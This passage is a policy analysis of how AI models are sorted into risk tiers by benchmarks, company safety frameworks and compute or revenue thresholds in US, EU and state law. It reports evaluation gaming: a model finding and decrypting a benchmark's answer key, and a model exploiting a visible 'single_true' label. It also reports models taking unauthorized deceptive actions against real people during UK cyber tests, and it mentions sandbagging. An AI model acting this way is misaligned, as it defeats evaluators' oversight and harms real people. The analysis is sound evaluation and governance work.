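Anyone who uses an index of this kind assumes that one number describes a model fairly well. Researchers test this assumption by using factor analysis and related methods to look for a single factor that could explain the differences between models' scores across many tests. Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, found that one factor explained 85% of the variation among 1,232 models on a public leaderboard. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws*, found that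 one factor explained nearly 80% for a different set of models and benchmarks, and that three factors together explained about 97%.

The samples partly explain these high figures. Both included models from very small to very large, and a large model beats a tiny one at almost everything. Leaderboards also contain many slightly altered copies of the same few models. A tier system most needs to distinguish between frontier models of similar strength. Among a dozen such models, the general factor has less variation to explain, and particular strengths should account for more of what remains.

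Epoch AI's analysis found a second pattern in benchmark scores, in addition to general capability. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Burnham, 2025) named it after Anthropic's Claude models, which tended to be better at acting as agents than their general level would suggest and weaker at vision and mathematics, making them a mild version of Model B.

The three invented models show how an index would treat such a profile. If their four areas count as four tests with the same difficulty and slope, the best-fitting ability depends only on a model's average score, which is 55 for Model A, 45 for Model B and 30 for Model C. With the difficulty set at 0 and the slope at 1, their abilities are 0.20, −0.20 and −0.85. The index ranks Model B, the cyber specialist, below Model A, the generalist, and predicts that Model B will score 45 in cyber, half its actual score. A regulator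 could use such errors to flag for closer review any model that does far better in one area than its index predicts.

### Saturation and contamination

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. On a logistic curve with a slope of 0.1, one extra point of ability adds about 2.5 percentage points to a score of 50%, but only 0.2 points to a score of 98%. Random error or a few wrong answer keys easily hide a difference that small.

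By the end of 2025, the best models scored above 90% on GPQA Diamond, the science benchmark on which o1 had improved so sharply, leaving little room to measure further gains. Cyber tests had the same problem. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model scored close to 100% on Cybench, a set of exercises from hacking competitions, when allowed repeated tries at each task. Anthropic acknowledged that its existing cyber benchmarks could no longer track progress.

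Saturation is less of a problem for a low threshold than for a high one. If every new model scores 98 on a test, the test can still show that a model has passed 60, but it no longer distinguishes between new models. It can't support a further tier for models much more capable than today's, because they would also score 98. Saturation also makes tiers defined relative to earlier models less reliable, because a lead over last year's best model may be luck when scores are near the maximum.

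Contamination is a different fault, in which a model has already been exposed to the questions or answers, usually in its training data. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from public software projects, was for a time the standard measure of coding ability, but OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, the company reported that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem for some tasks. It also found that many of the tasks models kept failing had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

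Models with internet access can also find the answers during the test. Anthropic described such a case in *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026). After many failed searches, the model guessed that its question came from a benchmark, worked out which one, then found and decrypted the answer key.

In a danger test, contamination mostly causes false alarms, because it makes a model look more capable than it is. Deliberate underperformance has the opposite effect. An index only partly reduces the problem of contamination. If every model has seen a benchmark's answers, its estimated difficulty will be too low and the ranking will barely change, but if only some models have seen them, the index will overrate those models. Keeping questions private and replacing them regularly are better defences. The NSA's classified tests have an advantage over public tests in this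 respect.

### From a high score to harm

Even a clean, unsaturated test shows only that a model can do the tasks in it. Most cyber exercises have a known solution and a clear signal of success, and nobody is defending the system. A real attack requires someone to attempt it, a way around the model's safeguards, and a target that doesn't notice in time. The model also has to add something to what attackers could already do with other tools.

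The same ability can also prevent harm. Executive Order 14409 provides for giving rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities access to covered frontier models, where appropriate, to strengthen their defences. A high cyber score is therefore a reason both to delay a model's release and to get it to defenders quickly.

A model's ability also does not determine how it behaves. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its cyber tests. Nolan reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours, and the institute had allowed internet access and switched off key safeguards. Still, both models are highly capable, and a regulator would not have known from a hacking score to expect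 fake accounts and deceptive emails to the maintainers of real software.

De Mooy would therefore use any trigger, whether a public number or a classified test, only as a screen. Officials would pair it with tests of dangerous capabilities, checks for changes after training, and information about how the developer releases the model and how many people it reaches. These additions matter most for a general index, because officials can't tell from an ability score of 150 whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. A cyber benchmark measures the danger more directly and can justify a stronger response, such as a short delay while officials test the model against defended systems, but permanent restrictions need evidence about a specific route to harm.

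## Danger levels in AI companies' safety frameworks

Each of the leading AI companies has described in words what a dangerously capable model could do, and its staff weigh whatever evidence they have to decide whether a new model fits the description. A cyber benchmark instead starts from tasks that are easy to score, and someone then has to work out how much danger a score implies. The companies adopted their frameworks voluntarily, but according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the frameworks have since served as a foundation for the frontier AI rules of California, New York and the EU.

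The three best-known are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026).

| Company | Areas | Levels | What a level triggers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry; cyber; AI self-improvement | High and Critical in each area | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group |
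| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by the model; automated research | Two for weapons, one for each of the others | A risk report that has to justify the safeguards | Senior executives, with outside review in some cases |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Critical capability levels, plus tracked capability levels in some areas | Protection against theft and misuse, and a written safety case | An internal governance body |

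### What the levels mean

OpenAI's levels date from April 2025 and cover only severe harm, which the company defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. In biology, a model rated High gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. A model rated Critical helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering process without a human. OpenAI also lists risks that it is only studying, such as models that copy themselves or deliberately do badly on tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that the company either doesn't understand these risks well enough yet or lacks good tests for them.

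In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how it complies with California and EU rules, describing the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. By August the company was rewriting the framework, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI still used the High and Critical levels for the models it released that autumn.

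According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, matched each capability level with a set of required protections, called AI Safety Levels. If Anthropic was about to reach the next level without adequate protections, it had to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that arrangement in February, and version 3.4, in force since July 8, keeps the new structure. That structure consists of recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of Anthropic's own safety plans, and risk reports. The AI Safety Levels remain in an appendix of notes, and another appendix covers commitments related to competitors.

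The February version of Anthropic's policy names four capabilities. Two are helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons and helping expert teams make new ones. The third is the opportunity for high-stakes sabotage, which arises when people rely heavily on a model and give it wide access. The fourth is automating research in fields where very fast progress could threaten international security. The list has no separate level for cyber capabilities. Reaching one of these thresholds no longer triggers an automatic pause. Instead, Anthropic has to explain in a risk report how serious the danger is and why its protections are good enough. The policy also sets out how Anthropic selects outside reviewers and what access they get.

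Google DeepMind's critical capability levels are points at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. Google DeepMind (2025) says it looks for early warnings that a model is approaching one of these levels, then makes a "holistic" assessment that ends in an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026, version 3.1 of the framework added tracked capability levels in some areas and merged two areas, AI research and misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend). ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a third-party summary, reports that an internal body must approve a model's safety case, a documented argument that the risks are under control, before the model can go into broad use.

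Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organization, published a framework in 2025 that sets a yellow line for early warning and a red line for intolerable risk in each area. The lines create three zones. A developer can release a model in the green zone with routine monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger protections and a controlled release, and one in the red zone requires suspending release, development or both. The zone also depends on who might misuse the model and where it will run. When the laboratory assessed recent models in seven areas that year, it found none in a red zone, but it placed most of them in the yellow zone for persuasion and could not rule out yellow for biology.

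The highest levels therefore mean different things. Red means stop, whereas Critical means the developer needs its strongest safeguards. A Critical model can still go on sale, as GPT-6 Astra did in September 2026.

### How four biology tests became one level

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, the safety document released with the model on September 3, 2026, is detailed enough to show how test scores lead to a danger level. To judge whether the model reached the High level in biology, OpenAI ran four tests of laboratory troubleshooting, because it believes hands-on skill is one of the main obstacles for a novice. Each test has a cut-off that OpenAI calls "indicative". Three of the cut-offs are roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and the one for tacit knowledge is the score that experts reach by consensus.

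| Test | Cut-off | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct | Sol | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% | 50.6% | 49.1% |
| Published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% | 44.4% | 34.9% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| Unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% | 45.3% | 38.6% |

Astra passes three of the four tests, but it passes the tacit knowledge test only because OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer. This is a sensible precaution, since a model that refuses might still have knowledge that a user could get out of it another way. But the danger level, which is meant to describe what a model can do, then depends partly on an assumption about questions the model didn't answer.

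On the reported scores, Sol and Luna each pass only two of the four tests, and OpenAI rated them High as well, so it wasn't following a majority rule. A rule requiring either one pass or two would fit all three models, but OpenAI states neither. It describes Astra's rating as precautionary and says that studies in real laboratories might overturn it. It also suspects that two of the tests Astra passed, those on tacit knowledge and unpublished protocols, are saturated, and it may retire them. Astra would then have one pass and one failure, and no published rule would determine its level.

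For Critical in biology, OpenAI used four other tests, most of them new and built on unpublished laboratory data. Where Astra usually refuses to help with such work, OpenAI also tested a version without the refusals. None of the results crossed a cut-off:

- On predicting which variants of a virus shell will package properly, Astra scored 0.528 against a cut-off of 0.600.
- On predicting how mutations change a human protein, its best score was 0.40 against 0.60.
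- On predicting which animal cells bat coronaviruses can enter, it was 0.45 against 0.75.
- On forecasting mutations as a bacterial virus evolves, where lower is better, it was 12.58 against 9.40.

OpenAI concluded that Astra isn't Critical in biology. The inference is easier here because all four results support it and most are well below their cut-offs. However, the cut-offs for the three new tests are preliminary. OpenAI says that setting them is "difficult", and it chose them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Luna never took these tests, because it had scored below an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every test for High.

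### The Critical rating in cyber

OpenAI treats a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The second is that it can devise a new kind of attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI published no score at which a model becomes Critical.

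OpenAI reached its rating in two stages. On August 7, after a few days of internal tests and expert opinions, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating. On September 1, it said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed the model met the threshold.

The automated test results are impressive but hard to interpret. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. OpenAI thinks contamination (test material in the training data) inflated the score. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 flaws disclosed in the summer of 2026, after the model's training data ended. Astra did far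 better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two zero-days (previously unknown flaws) that it had found itself. On another internal test, Astra broke 10 of 22 pieces of software similar to those OpenAI uses, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke one.

OpenAI's own experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra could delegate work to up to 64 copies of itself, and it had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the browser build they had given it lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra started from an ordinary user account and gained full control within 12 hours.

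Irregular, a security company that OpenAI hired as an outside tester, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, breaks the results down by difficulty. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the seven in the top "Elite" group. A cut-off based on those labels would have been unreliable, because Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones and GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate barely changed across the three lower groups, at 14%, 15% and 17%.

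A strict reader could doubt that this evidence meets either condition. One browser and one operating system are not "many" systems, and Irregular's result counts against the claim about hardened targets. Given this doubt, OpenAI chose the higher level, using human judgement and no formula. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group and leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient for launch, but doesn't say who chose the level.

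Because of the rating, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, encrypted the model's files, restricted its use inside the company, and initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. Constantin put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

### The British cyber range

The UK's AI Security Institute later did an outside check of the rating using cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where testers can safely stage attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's earlier range, a small and weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, gives the results for the hardest range, which has stronger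 security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

OpenAI rates both GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, Critical. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rates High, failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, and that the median cost of its runs was $168.

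Twelve attempts is a small sample, but the result is too lopsided to be luck. A model with a 78% success rate would succeed in all 12 attempts only about 5% of the time. The range also separated a High model from two Critical ones, as a test of that boundary should. It can't show which of the two Astra models is stronger, because neither failed.

The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating of both models. The results mainly concern the condition about complete attacks. Because they come from a single simulated network, they are weaker evidence of whether a model can find zero-days in many real systems, although the institute reports that both models did original security research during the test. The results also depend on the test conditions. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models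 more access at the start than the institute had intended.

Switching off the safeguards is right for a capability rating, because OpenAI needs to know what the model could do if someone stole it or jailbroke it. The lack of defenders and the head start are bigger problems, because the Critical level refers to hardened targets. The results make the rating considerably more plausible than in September, but they don't show that a member of the public could use Astra to break into a real company. Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that the National Cyber Security Centre still took the results seriously and said organizations must reassess their resilience now.

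### Different levels in different areas

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra Critical in cyber, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. It doesn't merge these ratings into an overall level. Each area has its own safeguards, so Astra kept the biology protections that go with High while its cyber protections rose to the standard for Critical. OpenAI also runs separate schemes for trusted users, so a vetted biology laboratory can get fuller answers about its own work without getting more help with hacking.

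OpenAI used to combine the areas into one overall score. In the first version of its framework, from late 2023, this was the model's highest score in any area, an example of the maximum rule. OpenAI could release a model only if its overall score after safeguards was "medium" or below, and could develop it further only if that score was "high" or below.

Present frameworks rate dangers separately by subject, but the highest level still governs security, internal use and release dates for the whole model. A company can tailor refusals to a subject, but it can't encrypt only the part of a model that stores knowledge of hacking. Astra's cyber rating therefore determined how OpenAI guards the entire model and when the company could release it. The new monitoring covers nearly all work in which Astra uses tools, and OpenAI warned that the monitoring might interrupt tasks with no obvious connection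 to cybersecurity.

The frameworks would treat Model B differently. Suppose that level 2 in the invented scheme stands for High and level 3 for Critical. With 90 in cyber, Model B would need OpenAI's strongest cyber safeguards and strict protection against theft, but no special restrictions on biology. Under the 2023 rule, its developer could not have released it until safeguards brought the cyber score down to medium. Anthropic's February list has no cyber level, so Model B has no obvious place on it. The zone system would put Model B in red and suspend its release if the red line were at level 3. Models A and C are below High in every area, so OpenAI's scheme would add no requirements for either.

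### The dispute over discretion

A company that writes the definitions, runs the tests and judges the results has a lot of room to reach the conclusion it prefers. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in a newsletter on frontier risk, welcomes the new tracked levels but finds the governance section thin and objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The same complaint applies to OpenAI's biology ratings, where a reader can see every score and still not know how many tests a model must pass to be rated High.

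The companies can also change the levels. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it stopped evaluating models for persuasion, an area in which its recent models had already reached "medium", as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported. It also dropped the distinction between low and medium. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, compared 12 company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All 12 provide for updates, but only eight set conditions for halting development. Anthropic's was one of the eight before its February revision.

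That revision is the critics' best example, because it removed Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause. Outsiders who relied on that promise now have reason to trust the next one less.

Anthropic (2026) defended the change partly by arguing that its models had come close to some thresholds and nobody could show whether they had passed them. Models now did well on most of the quick biology tests, so the results could no longer show that the risk was low, but they didn't prove that it was high. Trials in real laboratories gave better evidence but took so long that stronger models were out before the results came in.

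OpenAI's experience backs this up. It had to retire both tests it used for the High level in cybersecurity because its models had saturated them. On an old biology test, some versions of a model inferred from the label "single_true", which the testers had left visible in the software, that each question had a single right answer. OpenAI also had to improve the public grading program for another test because it was not accurate enough. A company bound to a fixed score on any of these tests would have relied on a misleading result.

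This is a strong argument for replacing tests and for letting people overrule a misleading result, but a much weaker one for changing what happens once a model reaches a level. OpenAI could replace its cyber tests without changing its definition of Critical, and outsiders were able to check the British results against that definition. Anthropic's decision to drop the pause needs a different justification, and the company gave one when it argued that less careful developers would carry on if it stopped alone. That may well be correct, but it is a claim about competition and would apply even with better tests.

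The Astra ratings also count against the cruder form of the criticism. OpenAI chose the higher level in each doubtful case it disclosed, despite real disadvantages to itself. It did so for Sol and Luna after two passes out of four, and for Astra after Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets. Discretion can make a company more careful than a formula would, but outsiders have no assurance that the company will be as careful next time.

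Companies could give up some control and still keep most of this flexibility. Before testing a model, OpenAI could publish which tests count and how many passes would earn a High rating, then explain any departure from that rule. Companies could go further and replace part of their judgement with formulas. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 30, proposes a starting point for safety standards that all developers would share. Shared standards would at least make it harder for one company to redefine a level alone. Outside reviewers also need to see a model early enough for their findings to affect its launch. The British institute published its results almost three months after GPT-6 Astra went on sale, too late to have changed the terms of its launch if they had contradicted OpenAI's rating.

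## Laws that combine several tests

A company's safety staff can use their judgment to choose a level of oversight when test results conflict. Legislators have less discretion because a court may have to decide whether their law covers a particular developer. So they write most coverage tests as conditions that a developer either meets or doesn't, such as a training run above 10^26 FLOP or revenue above $500 million, and join them with "and" or "or".

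Whether a law joins its tests with "or" or "and" matters as much as the thresholds it sets. Each test added with "or" can bring in more models, while each one added with "and" can exempt some. Suppose two tests each miss 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 20% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. A law that joins them with "or" misses only 4% of the dangerous models (0.2 × 0.2) but flags 36% of the harmless ones (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). A law that joins them with "and" misses 36% of the dangerous models and flags 4% of the harmless ones. The tests in real laws often overlap more than this. Two of the texts below pair compute with the cost of compute, which are almost the same measure, so adding the second changes little until prices change.

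### How SB 1047 went from "or" to "and"

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, switched from one word to the other on its way through the legislature in 2024. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares the two versions. The one that passed the state senate in May covered a model if:

compute > 10^26 FLOP OR expected performance at least equal to that of a 10^26 FLOP model from 2024

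The second test allowed for better algorithms. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, the state assembly amended it repeatedly, and the final version covered a model if:

(compute > 10^26 FLOP AND compute cost > $100 million) OR (fine-tuned from a covered model with at least 3×10^25 FLOP AND compute cost > $10 million)

The May version would have covered more models as algorithms improved. The final version would have covered fewer as chips got cheaper, because of its $100 million cost floor. At first the floor would have excluded nobody, because a run of 10^26 operations cost more than that in 2024. But if renting chips cost less than $1 per 10^18 operations, a run of 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million, and the cost floor alone would decide which models the law covered. At 50 cents, a developer would need more than 2×10^26 operations to exceed the floor.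 Model C, at exactly 2×10^26, would not be covered, while Model A, at 3×10^26 and $150 million, would be.

Neither version covers Model B. The May version included a capability test, but the test used benchmarks of general performance, and Model B is weak at almost everything except hacking.

President Biden's 2023 executive order came closer. Its broad definition joined several conditions with "and", including tens of billions of parameters and strong performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. But it joined the dangers themselves with "or", so a model that was strong only in offensive cyber could qualify. Model B would probably have met this definition if it had enough parameters. The reporting duties, however, rested on a simpler placeholder definition until the Commerce Department wrote its own:

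compute > 10^26 FLOP OR (compute > 10^23 FLOP AND mainly biological sequence data)

Model B meets neither condition. The biological route is still a good example of using "or" to cover specialized models, because it set a threshold a thousand times lower for a kind of model that could be dangerous even if it did little else well.

### The EU's presumption and the ways around it

The EU AI Act has a special category for a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Article 51 puts a model in it if:

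the model has high-impact capabilities (presumed above 10^25 FLOP, unless the developer rebuts this) OR the European Commission designates it

A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP falls in the tier by default, but the Commission can also designate a model trained with less. The Act can therefore correct both kinds of error that a compute threshold makes, using rebuttal to exclude models that the threshold wrongly captures and designation to add models that it misses.

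To rebut the presumption, a developer has to show that its model's capabilities are inferior to those of the most advanced models, as the Center for Data Innovation explains. Model C's developer has a good case, since the model's best score in any area is 35. Model A is harder to judge because its score of 55 in every area might be well behind the leaders or fairly close to them, depending on what other companies have released. The comparison is relative, so a developer whose rebuttal fails this year might succeed next year with the same model.

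Model B took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, so the Act's presumption of high-impact capabilities doesn't apply to it. The Commission could still designate it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It would have to find that Model B's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities, taking into account seven criteria in Annex XIII. These include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, benchmark results, and the number of registered business users and end users. The Act doesn't weight the criteria or state how many a model must meet. An official could therefore defend designating Model B because of its score of 90 in cyber, or declining to because it is small, has few users and does badly on general benchmarks.

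The two corrections also differ in who has to produce the evidence. Above 10^25 FLOP, the developer has to show that its model is weaker than the presumption implies, and it has the test results to do so. Below 10^25 FLOP, the Commission has to make the case for designation, and it may not know the model exists. Developers also have a strong incentive to contest a mistaken presumption, but no incentive to tell the Commission about a capable model that falls below the threshold, so rebuttal should work better than designation.

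A purely mechanical test is more predictable, but it would permanently exclude Model B. The EU's design is a reasonable compromise because the presumption settles most cases and leaves discretion for the unusual ones. The design would be better if the Commission said how much weight it gives to a very high score in a single dangerous area. Otherwise, a specialist developer can't tell whether to expect designation.

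### The template that three states share

California's SB 53 has no rebuttal and no designation. Its text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, creates two tiers of developer:

frontier developer: compute > 10^26 FLOP

large frontier developer: compute > 10^26 FLOP AND revenue > $500 million

The revenue test counts the gross revenue of the developer and its affiliates (companies under common control) in the previous calendar year. A developer enters the lower tier as soon as it starts a training run large enough to meet the compute test. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, most of the law's requirements apply only to developers that meet both tests. A developer that meets only the compute test mainly has to publish a short report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

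The definitions in SB 53 contain further conditions, all of which a model must meet. A frontier model must be a foundation model, meaning one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A model trained only on virus genomes would fail that test, however much compute its training used. SB 53 therefore leaves out such models, which the 2023 executive order treated as a special danger.

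SB 53 also requires that a frontier developer has itself used the threshold amount of compute, or intends to. The total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, but a start-up that uses little compute to fine-tune another company's frontier model still seems to fall outside the law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the bill behind the Illinois law, states this condition less explicitly. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether these laws cover them.

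SB 53 became narrower as it moved through the legislature. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators responded to opponents by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluding foundation models below the compute threshold.

New York began with a different formula. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined a frontier model as one that met either of two tests:

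(compute > 10^26 FLOP AND compute cost > $100 million) OR (distilled from such a model AND compute cost > $5 million)

The distillation test covered some of the small models that a compute threshold misses. At $1 per 10^18 operations, training Model B would cost $8 million. If its developer had distilled it from a covered model, that would have been enough to meet New York's cost requirement for a frontier model. It still might not have qualified, because the Act also required the smaller model to have capabilities "similar or equivalent" to its teacher's, and Model B might match its teacher only in cyber.

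Even then, the developer might have had no duties. The Act imposed them only on large developers, defined as those that had trained a frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A start-up would have had to train 13 models like Model B, at $8 million each, to pass $100 million. Requiring developers to meet both conditions removed most of the apparent breadth that came from letting a model qualify under a single test. The distillation test would mainly have applied to small models that big companies made from their own large ones.

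Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She objected that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, signed in March 2026, repealed the original article. The amended version, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's tests almost word for word and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

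These amendments both widened and narrowed the law's reach. With the cost floor removed, falling chip prices can no longer exempt models from the law. But a small model can now acquire a frontier model's abilities through distillation without being covered, because the amendments also removed the distillation test. They also define a large developer by its revenue instead of its spending on compute, so a well-funded laboratory with little revenue, which would have been a large developer under the December text, no longer is one.

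Illinois then copied the template in SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard, since developers of frontier models will operate in all three states. The revenue test has greater consequences in Illinois, the only one of the three states to require annual outside audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

A common standard makes compliance easier, but it also means that a model outside one state's law is outside the others too. Model B is outside all three. The Carnegie Endowment notes a real case from the autumn of 2025, when DeepSeek's latest models fell below the threshold even though US government testers had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Weak safeguards aren't the same as dangerous capability, but the finding shows that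 a model below the threshold can still concern a regulator.

### Three tiers in the FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), or FRONTIER Act, in the US House of Representatives. It tests compute, revenue and spending together:

frontier developer: compute > 10^26 FLOP

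large frontier developer: compute > 10^26 FLOP AND revenue > $50 million AND AI spending ≥ $1 billion

very large frontier developer: compute > 10^26 FLOP AND revenue > $5 billion AND AI spending ≥ $10 billion

Revenue and spending are totals for the previous 36 months, including affiliates, and developers recalculate them on the first day of each month. The lower revenue test, $50 million over three years, averages less than $17 million a year, so a company needs few customers to pass it. AI spending covers development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, however the company accounts for it.

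The base tier closes a gap in an earlier federal draft from June. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, that draft counted a company as a frontier developer only if it had more than $50 million in revenue. A laboratory that relied on investors' money instead of revenue could have trained the most capable model in the world and had no duties as a frontier developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would at least have to publish reports on its models and disclose serious incidents.

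The gap remains in the upper tiers. Take a developer that has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, spent $10 billion on AI in the past three years, including several hundred million on compute for that model, and sold nothing. It has spent enough for the very large tier, but it fails both revenue tests and stays in the base tier. It doesn't have to publish a safety framework, pay for an annual audit or hire a licensed organization to assess its safeguards. The same developer would have very different positions under other texts:

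| Text | Position of a developer with $10 billion of spending and no revenue |
|---|---|
| RAISE Act, December 2025 | Large developer |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act and SB 315 | Frontier developer, but not a large one |
| Federal draft, June 2026 | Outside the law |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Base tier |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text | Covered, if it spent over $1 billion on research and development last year |

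Once the developer starts selling and its total revenue passes $50 million, it moves up to the large tier at the start of the next month. It can't reach the very large tier until that revenue passes $5 billion, even if its spending rises to $50 billion. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, describes the upper tiers as "keyed to AI-related development expenditures", but that is true only for developers with enough revenue.

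The revenue test adds very little to the large tier. Any developer that meets the other conditions has spent at least $1 billion on AI, so removing the revenue test would add only companies that spent that much and earned $50 million or less. Such a company can afford an audit. The test would save it some money, but wouldn't protect any developer that most people would call small.

The spending test, by contrast, keeps companies out of the upper tiers when most of their revenue comes from other businesses and they spend relatively little on AI. Suppose a supermarket chain with $100 billion in annual sales trains one model above 10^26 FLOP for $150 million. California would treat it as a large frontier developer because of its grocery sales. The FRONTIER Act would keep it in the base tier unless its AI spending reached $1 billion. Spending is easier to dispute than revenue, since a company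 can argue about which salaries or data centres are "attributable" to AI. But the bill already requires a spending figure for its upper tiers, so dropping the revenue test wouldn't add to these disputes.

The difference between the state and federal tests matters because the July bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties in the areas it covers, a provision its sponsors aimed at the three state laws. Neither test is stricter in every case. A company with $600 million in annual revenue that spends $300 million a year on AI is a large developer in California, but it would be in the base tier under the FRONTIER Act because its spending over 36 months comes to $900 million. A company with $100 million in annual revenue that spends $500 million a year on AI would be large under the FRONTIER Act but not in California.

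### Whether a developer's size is a fair test

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added SB 53's first revenue threshold, $100 million, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". Representative Scott Franklin makes a similar case for the FRONTIER Act in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), arguing that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way".

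This is a good argument about cost, since a large company can more easily afford an audit. Revenue is also a convenient measure. When California's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions each year, it must consider whether a developer can apply them before training, how simple they are, and whether outsiders can verify them. The previous year's revenue does well on all three, and much better than a capability test.

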